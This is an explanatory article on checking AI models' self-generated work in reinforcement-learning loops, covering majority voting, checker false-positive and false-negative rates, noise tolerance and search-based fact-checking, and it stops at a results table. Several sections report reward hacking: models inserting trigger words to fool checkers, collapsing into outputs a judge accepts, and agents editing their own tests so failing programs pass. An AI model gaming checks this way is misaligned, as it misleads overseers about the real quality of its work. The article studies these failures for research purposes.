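# Checking an AI model's self-generated work by retrieval, simulation, experiment and real-world outcomes

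## The verification gap and the checks that lie outside the model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further on particular tasks. For mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, this further training now usually relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *LongZero* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over long texts, describes this method as the standard recipe.

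The recipe needs questions and scores. People used to supply both, which is slow and expensive. Since 2025, several research groups have used a self-generated curriculum, in which the model, or a copy of it, writes the tasks that the model then learns to solve. This still requires a checker, or verifier, which is anything that scores a model's answer as right or wrong, or as better or worse.

The verification gap is the set of tasks that a model can attempt but for which no easy and reliable check exists. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won. Most of what people want from a language model has no such rules. A program can confirm a formal proof or run a piece of code, but no comparable program can check a medical diagnosis, a market forecast or a claim about history.

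### How the loop works

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest versions in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. A proposer receives a single prompt with a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. A solver, which shares the proposer's weights, samples several answers, and a checker scores them. Training then updates both roles, rewarding the solver for good answers and the proposer when the solver succeeds some of the time. This pushes the proposer toward questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

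Chen and colleagues did not use the proposer's answers as an answer key, because the proposer and solver come from the same pretrained model and there is no reason to trust one over the other. For arithmetic and algebra, they treated the solver's most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it. For programming, the proposer wrote five unit tests (small programs that run the code on a known input and check the output), and the solver's reward was the fraction its code passed. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and a coding variant improved from 32% to 39% on contest problems. A control run that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 55% on linear equations, so rewarding matching answers helped less there than the 16-point gain suggests.

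The update step shows why so much hangs on the checker. In the basic algorithm, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, each answer y gets an "advantage":

A(y) = r(y) − average of r over the answers to the same question

Here r(y) is the checker's score, and the update pushes the probability of each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage. Suppose the model samples eight answers and the checker marks two of them right. The average score is 0.25, so those two get an advantage of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. The formula uses only the checker's scores, so if one of the two answers marked right is actually wrong, the update strengthens it as much as it would a correct answer. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

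Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems in two separate runs, one checking its answers against the true answers and the other against a majority vote among the model's own answers. At first both runs improved at about the same rate. Somewhere between 400 and 600 training steps, the majority-vote run peaked at roughly three quarters of the true-answer run's final performance, and then its performance collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer whatever the question, so its answers always matched the majority and earned full reward. On two other problem sets, the majority-vote run matched the true-answer run's peak, so majority voting can provide a useful training signal for a while.

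### From proof checkers to self-judgment

Checkers fall along a scale, with formal checkers at one end. These are programs that decide correctness by fixed rules, such as a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof) or a test suite. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this kind of checker. A single model proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code shows whether its answers are correct.

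Self-judgment is at the other end. The model scores its own answers or takes a majority vote among them, or a similar model scores them with no outside information. Self-judgment is easy to run and applies to any question, but it is often wrong. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, had people examine 500 questions that models had written about images during this kind of training. The raters found that 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the labels from a model acting as judge were wrong.

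Partial external grounding lies between the two. It means scoring work with information from outside the model, though the scoring can be wrong, incomplete, slow or expensive. That information can come from a search engine, a collection of documents, a physics simulator, a laboratory assay, users' behaviour or an event whose outcome will be known next month.

Some checks lie only partly outside the model. A model's own unit tests run like a formal checker, but their content comes from the model. Heakl and colleagues propose another mixed method. The model turns an image into a structured record, fixed programs write a question from the record and compute its answer, and the model then confirms the underlying facts one short claim at a time. Human raters found 94% of these answers correct, against 76% for majority voting. The model is still the only judge of what the picture shows, but it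 judges simple facts, such as whether a mug is blue, and a program does the counting.

Whether partial, noisy checks are good enough to train on matters for risk and for forecasts of how broadly AI will overtake people. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback may stop carrying useful information once a model approaches the level of the people who give it. Formal checkers don't have this limit, which is one reason to expect self-training to pass human level first in mathematics and code. If partial checks turn out to be good enough, the same could happen in biology, engineering or business strategy, without human experts to set the pace or notice what the model was learning. Otherwise, progress in those fields will still depend on human data and judgment.

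### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
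5. Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties of verifiability would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because people selected the benchmarks for being checkable. He is more convincing when he explains the mechanism, which is that a fast, clean check allows many weight updates, each with a lot of signal.

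Effort spent in advance can change these properties and move a task out of the verification gap. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a program. Other tasks remain hard to check, such as judging a new diet. Anyone can propose one in seconds, but finding out whether it helps the general population takes years. Partial checks tend to have some of Wei's properties but lack others. The outcome of a forecast gives a score that few would dispute but arrives late, while a simulator may quickly return a score that tracks reality poorly.

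### The generation-verification gap

A similar name belongs to a different notion. The generation-verification gap measures how much better a model is at picking a correct answer from several than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f and a verifier g, which may be the same model:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the expected quality of f's answers by the true standard. The score that g assigns to an answer is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. So f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after g has filtered them. If a model gets 40% of questions right, and 55% of the answers it approves of are right, the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative version that divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, because a model that is already 99%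 accurate can gain only one point.

Small sudoku puzzles show the difference between the verification gap and the generation-verification gap. A few lines of code can check a completed grid, so sudoku lies outside the verification gap. Yet when Song and colleagues had models check their own four-by-four grids, a model with 7 billion parameters had a generation-verification gap of about zero, meaning that its approval did not indicate whether a grid was correct. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family solved only 9% of the puzzles but had a gap of 17 points. Writing is the reverse case. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites models that prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, but no objective measure can establish whether the preference is right.

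Evidence for a gap in factual knowledge is mixed. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on trivia questions at every model size they tried, and concluded that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Davidson and colleagues, however, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. This gap for half-learned facts usually closed with more exposure. When training replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A loop that used such a model as its own checker would keep rewarding outdated answers.

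### What happens when nothing comes in from outside

Self-improvement depends on a positive verification gap, and the gap closes as training continues. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers to grade-school mathematics problems that the models had generated and approved themselves. The gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. The answers also became less diverse, and the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right fell, probably because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they seldom gave.

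*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in a full proposer-solver loop. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger's main reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer, so the reward peaks when p is one half. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the answers agree, and the most common answer becomes its label. Over three rounds a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks.

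Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate count judged by Google's Gemini, 71% were correct after one round and 42% after four. Either model can be wrong, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it clearly fell. It fell because the design rewards the Challenger for finding questions on which the Solver's answers are split, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

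In the fourth round, the model's benchmark scores dropped. Bad labels can't fully explain the drop, because the smallest model in the study began to decline while 71% of its labels were still correct, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generated also makes its output less varied. The lead author told VentureBeat that the work was a proof of concept.

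Some loops last longer. In *MM-Zero* (2026), where models write code that draws images and then learn to answer questions about them, average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. Model size also seems to help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 12 billion parameters or more come closer to the results of training on true answers. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues argue that researchers blame the reward too much. In their experiments, a strict gate on which tasks entered training kept self-play stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself, and no reward prevented collapse once they removed the gate. This is a real objection to treating answer-scoring as the whole problem, but the gate is itself a check on tasks, and it too needs something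 to make it reliable.

The most direct test of self-checking comes from agents that rewrite code without changing the model's weights. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to improve programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model edited both the program and the tests that judged it, while the researchers measured real performance with a hidden evaluation. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the finished program scored below the random-play reference on the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for Pong passed all of its own tests but got the lowest possible score in the game. Some of the shortfall arose because the hidden evaluation altered the games' dynamics in ways the agents could not see, but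 conditions also tend to change in deployment.

Guo and colleagues add a bound on the error rates of any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a harmless edit and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then α + β ≥ 1 − TV, where TV (the total variation distance) measures how much the visible evidence differs between the two cases. If harmless and harmful edits produce almost the same visible evidence, with a TV of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. Where the visible evidence does separate harmless edits from harmful ones, the bound allows both error rates to be small.

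Their remedy is a small outside audit. The system plays the old and new programs on secret game instances, reports only "accept" or "reject" to the agent, and restores the old program if the new one is clearly worse. In the game Breakout, this raised the average final score for all six models they tried, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. When they also showed the agents the audit's numerical scores, five of the six did worse. In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could trigger a return to the old version, and 15.4 with the secret audit, so most of the gain came from being able to restore the old version. The audit also made mistakes, in one run accepting an edit that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the program's real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

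## How a checker's errors limit what a model can learn from it

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The false positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate, FN, is the share of right answers it rejects.

False positive and false negative rates can both be high, even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two checkers on one set of competition problems. A rule-based program, which compares the final answer with an answer key, produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model acting as judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Many of the rule-based errors come from notation, as when a program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses this to measure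 false negatives without human raters. It rewrites the correct answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection must be an error. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four settings of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites.

### From error rates to a training signal

Let r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the score that the checker gives. Assume for now that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer then scores 1 with probability FP, so its expected score is FP. A right answer scores 1 unless the checker rejects it, so its expected score is 1 − FN. One line covers both cases:

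expected r = FP + J × r*, where J = 1 − FP − FN

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the difference between the two expected scores. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average score. If a share a of the answers to a question is right, the average expected score is FP + J × a, and the expected advantage of an answer is:

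(FP + J × r*) − (FP + J × a) = J × (r* − a)

FP cancels, leaving J(r* − a), where r* − a is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. So as long as J is positive, random error makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2 in its main experiments with artificial errors, which gives J = 0.7. With two right answers out of eight, as in the earlier example, a perfect checker gives right answers an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. With the noisy checker, the average expected score is 0.275, so right answers get an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.275 = 0.525 and wrong ones get 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175. Both are 70% of the perfect checker's values. In any single group, the checker may still pass a wrong answer and fail a right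 one, and these chance errors average out only over many updates.

Most current systems also divide each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantage of right and wrong answers is then J/σ. For a simplified model of training, they derive how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes over time:

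rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and if it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, nothing changes on average. As long as J stays above zero, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors, accuracy switched from rising to falling around J = 0, as predicted.

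The claim about the model's final performance assumes unlimited training. In the same experiments at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi's model reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that noise leads to a strictly worse final model, and its noisy runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of this disagreement to the training set-up. The runs in *Noise-corrected GRPO* had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise multiplies the reward signal by J but doesn't weaken the penalty, so the model ends up closer to the original.

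### Why hard tasks are worse

The same checker can be useful on an easy task and nearly useless on a hard one. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on both tasks, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.8 for each. A model makes 1,000 attempts at each task. On the easy task, half the attempts are right, so the checker accepts 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and 90% of the accepted answers are right. On the hard task, only 1% of the attempts are right, so the checker accepts 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, and only about 8% of the accepted answers are right.

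This does the most harm when a developer trains directly on the accepted answers, because 92% of the training data on the hard task would be wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't help. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on programs that sample until an answer passes the tests, which found that false positives limit accuracy no matter how much computing is used.

Reinforcement learning is less affected, because the average update still favours right answers, but the signal is weak when right answers are rare. With eight attempts per question and a 1% success rate, 92% of groups contain no right answer. With a perfect checker, these groups would have no effect on training. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers will pass at least one in 57% of these groups, and the update will then make a wrong answer more likely. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's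 rewards, weakens the signal further. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 80% of its error-free size when half the attempts succeed, but only 26% when 1% do.

In a self-generated curriculum, false positives can also reward the proposer for writing questions that have no valid answer. If the checker passes 10% of wrong answers, such a question looks like a hard one that the solver sometimes gets right.

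A checker with low precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) can still be useful if training uses its verdicts as weak evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a tool-based checker in which only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were right. Using its verdicts to weight a majority vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse.

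This arithmetic treats FP and FN as constants, but for partial checks they may vary. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker with no answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As the answering model got stronger, the checker's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

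### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how a checker's errors affect learning on short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 problems and tested it on another 90. Each problem came with three unit tests, which served as the error-free checker. The score is the average share of tests passed, less a small penalty for answers without a code block. The model scored 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 when trained with the error-free checker.

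In the main sweep, Plesner and colleagues flipped the pass/fail verdicts on all 16 answers to a question together with probability p, so FP and FN both equal p. The average peak score was 0.896 at p = 0.2, 0.880 at p = 0.3, 0.817 at p = 0.4 and 0.599 at p = 0.5, with three to six runs at each noisy setting. A checker with J = 0.4 (p = 0.3) therefore lowered the score by about two points, though they warn that the intervals around these averages allow larger losses.

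A second sweep varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the peak score for each combination.

| | FP 0.05 | FP 0.15 | FP 0.30 | FP 0.40 | FP 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FN 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| FN 0.15 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| FN 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| FN 0.40 | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| FN 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

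Nearly every cell reports a single run, and these runs all use the same random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. The clearest pattern is that scores fall when both error rates are high.

The bottom-right cell has J = 0, so in theory the model should make no progress and stay near 0.487, yet it scored 0.781. The main reason is probably the penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block, which the artificial noise did not affect. Even with the test results scrambled, answers with code scored higher on average than answers without it. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before writing any code, so learning to finish its answers could raise its score without improving its programming. A peak score also reflects only the best moment of a run. In the main sweep at p = 0.5, where J is also zero, the average score near the end of training was only 0.355 and varied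 greatly between runs.

The grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. For each group of answers, the program randomly chose whether to turn all fails into passes and whether to turn all passes into fails. If it made only one of these changes, every working program in the group got the same score, and the model learned nothing from the tests. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal almost unchanged. Rad and colleagues' results at J = 0.3 are better evidence, and they suggest that false positives do more damage.

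Both sweeps also used a less harmful kind of noise, which flips the results for a whole group of answers at once. Each flip reverses the update, but the updates still go in the correct direction on average if this happens less than half the time. Errors on individual answers scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues found peak scores of about 0.89 when errors affected whole groups and about 0.86 when they affected answers or single test results independently. A search-based check or a simulator can easily pass one answer and fail an equally good one, so the lower figure is the better guide to partial checks.

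Tolerance of checker errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the scores on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72%, against 76% with clean scores, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although at J = 0.4 learning should only slow down. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen models can improve for reasons that have little to do with the checker, so high scores under noise are weaker evidence of tolerance than they seem. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard benchmark, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark.

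All of these experiments drew fresh errors each time the model saw a question. A partial check may instead repeat the same error every time, as when a document in its collection contains a false date. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested fixed errors by using wrong answers as the answer key. Models trained this way did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. Earlier work had claimed that models learn nearly as well from labels that are all wrong, but some of its labels were correct, and Zhu and Kang removed these before training. In a database-query task, real human errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. None of the improved training algorithms they tried did much better than the basic one.

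### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides a checker's errors into random and systematic ones, which is the most important distinction here. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else about the question or the answer. The chance of a systematic error depends on some other feature of them, such as a word or a format.

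A model can exploit a checker's errors only if they are systematic. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so the model gains nothing by writing one wrong answer rather than another, and FP stays constant during training. A systematic error makes answers with a certain feature pass more often, so training makes that feature more common. Suppose a checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, and one wrong answer in a hundred contains it. FP is then only 0.01. Once the model uses the word in every answer, every answer passes, so FP is 1 and J is 0.

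Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true answer, and built known faults into the checker. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting right answers that used a common way of formatting equations had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. False positives did more harm:

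- When the checker accepted answers that were close to the true value, FP rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then got full marks, and progress stalled.
- When it accepted anything containing "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound working. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi.
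- When it accepted anything containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model began to write Python-like code with an invented output underneath, in place of doing the sum.

The last two checkers had almost the same fault but produced very different models. The difference came from the habit that accompanied the word and how often the model used the word before training. Egashira and colleagues also found that one asymmetric error pattern caused collapse, while its symmetric counterpart caused only a plateau despite a strictly higher error rate. Developers therefore can't use an error rate measured before training to determine whether a checker is safe to train against.

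These faults were artificial, but real checkers also have faults that models find without help. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run against a language-model judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Systematic errors do not always cause such a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined unit tests with gaps that let some wrong programs pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps raised the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. Each gap was specific to a particular task, so the model had no general trick to learn.

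More generally, pushing up an imperfect checker's score eventually stops improving the real quality of the work and can reduce it. This is known as reward over-optimization. Plesner and colleagues saw this pattern when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, real performance peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. Both judges accepted more than 90% of working programs, so accepting good work was not enough to prevent the decline with the smaller judge. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The same pattern appears when coding agents tamper with their tests, and when a model trained to imitate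 an expensive check stops matching that check's results.

Stopping at the peak requires a second, more trustworthy measure of performance, because the training score doesn't show when performance starts to fall. Occasional use of a perfect checker gives only limited help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report them, using the perfect checker on every tenth step meant that learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse took a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. Few tasks that need a partial check could be scored accurately that often.

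### Correcting for known error rates

If FP and FN are known, it is possible to adjust the training signal. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The backward correction solves the equation for the expected score to get an estimate of the true one:

corrected score = (r − FP) / J

If a checker's false-positive rate (FP) is 0.1 and its false-negative rate (FN) is 0.2, then J = 1 − FP − FN = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a rejected one. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its reward averages exactly 1, while a wrong answer's reward averages 0. The correction also increases variance, because dividing by a small J amplifies random fluctuations in the reward.

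The forward correction uses only FN, giving accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected answers a weight of FN − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. The model learns by moving away from wrong answers, and the average update still points in the correct direction.

Cai and colleagues estimated the rule-based checker's false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of its rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with the uncorrected checker. Using a language model as the sole judge did worse than the rules for every model. The forward correction helped much more in a test with artificial errors that depended on the answer's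 format, where it raised accuracy from 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%, to 31.9%. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points for the method in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimated error rates from a labelled sample.

It is not obvious why these corrections help, because random error already preserves the direction of the update and both corrections only shift and stretch the scores. Cai and colleagues point out that the usual normalisation, which subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, cancels the corrections, so they apply them without it. Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in learning rate. If they are right, tuning the learning rate might provide some of the benefit.

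Both corrections assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If they also depend on the answer's style, the update gains an extra term equal to the covariance between the error and the features that training can change. This term drives a model toward a trigger word, and neither correction removes it. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger. The forward correction also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even with the true error rates. Error rates are also hard to estimate for partial checks, because this requires a sample of answers whose correctness is known, and partial checks are usually used because such answers are scarce.

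### Where repeated filtering leads

In many systems, a model repeatedly generates data, a checker discards some of it, and the model trains on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves where this process ends in a simple case.

Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number y from inputs x using a list of coefficients. The true coefficients are θ*. The checker has its own idea of them, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", and it accepts a data point if y lies close enough to the value that θc predicts. In each round, the current model generates data, the checker filters it, and a new model is fitted to what survives. Points far from the checker's prediction tend to drop out, so the new model lands nearer to θc than the old one did. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model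 and θc is at most:

ρ²ᵏ × (starting squared distance) + (a term for sampling noise)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, ten rounds reduce the first term to about 1% of its starting value. The second term goes to zero if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model therefore converges to θc regardless of where it started or where θ* is, and a stricter filter only makes it converge faster.

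Early gains can therefore mislead. A model fitted to a small amount of real data is noisy, and a slightly biased checker can remove more error from noise than it adds through bias, so the first rounds improve the model. Later rounds replace what the model learned from real data with what is built into the checker, and the remaining error approaches the distance between θc and θ*. If the checker's bias is larger than the original model's error from noise, the process makes the model worse overall.

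Experiments on larger models are consistent with this, but they don't prove that it extends to them. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a filter rated most realistic. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker filters, image quality stopped improving early or declined. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then levelled off, even though its filter ranked the summaries against human-written references.

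The proof assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists, that the model has the right form to represent it, and that the checker never changes. Language models satisfy the first two assumptions loosely at best. The third holds for some kinds of partial check but not others. A fixed document collection or a simulator with fixed equations has a centre of its own, and the theorem suggests that long training will move a model toward the checker's mistakes as well as its knowledge. A laboratory experiment or a forecast that resolves next month brings in new information each time, so its centre can lie at the truth, apart from any consistent bias in the measurement.

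## Fact-checking a model's claims by search

Search can find written evidence on a wider range of questions than any other partial check. Developers use it mainly against hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Training on mathematics and code doesn't eliminate hallucinations and may make them worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions that call for long answers. It found web support for 45% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, and for 38% of those made by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 51% for Qwen 2.5.

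### From an answer to a score

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by scoring each claim separately. Suppose a model writes this biography:

"Rosalind Franklin was a chemist born in London in 1920. She took Photo 51, an X-ray image of DNA, and won a Nobel Prize in 1962. Her aunt taught her to bake. Her work remains inspiring."

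A typical check has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims and drops opinions, such as the last sentence. Six claims remain: Franklin's profession, birthplace, birth year, photograph, prize and baking lessons.
2. It makes each claim self-contained. "Her aunt taught her to bake" is useless as a search query, so it becomes "Rosalind Franklin's aunt taught her to bake".
3. A search engine looks for passages about each claim.
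4. A language model acting as judge reads the passages and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. It finds support for the first three claims. It rejects the prize, because Franklin died in 1958 and the 1962 prize for the structure of DNA went to Crick, Watson and Wilkins. It finds nothing about baking. It accepts the claim about Photo 51, because many web pages credit Franklin, although Raymond Gosling, a student working under her, took the image.
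5. A program adds up the results. Four of six claims have support, so the answer's precision is 67%.

FActScore used Wikipedia for evidence. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SAFE, which uses Google Search and rewrites claims to make them self-contained. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and when the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. Checking an answer with SAFE cost about $0.19, compared with an estimated $4 for human raters. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It uses the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

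Researchers built these tools to measure finished models. The tools were too slow for training, which needs a score for every sampled answer. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and judgments in parallel. The checking used 32 high-end GPUs, compared with 40 for the rest of the training.

### Why precision alone is a poor reward

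Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, ignores how much the answer covers, so "Rosalind Franklin was a chemist" scores 100%. Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is greater than the answer's current precision. A claim with a 60% chance of being supported raises the expected score of an answer at 45% precision but lowers that of an answer at 90%. As precision improves, training therefore favours safer and safer statements, which may have little to do with the question.

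Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in an early experiment that also rewarded detail. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but barely addressed the question.

Their final reward has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

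The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also lowers the score of very short answers, since one correct claim out of one earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, R is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the last two terms.

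They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
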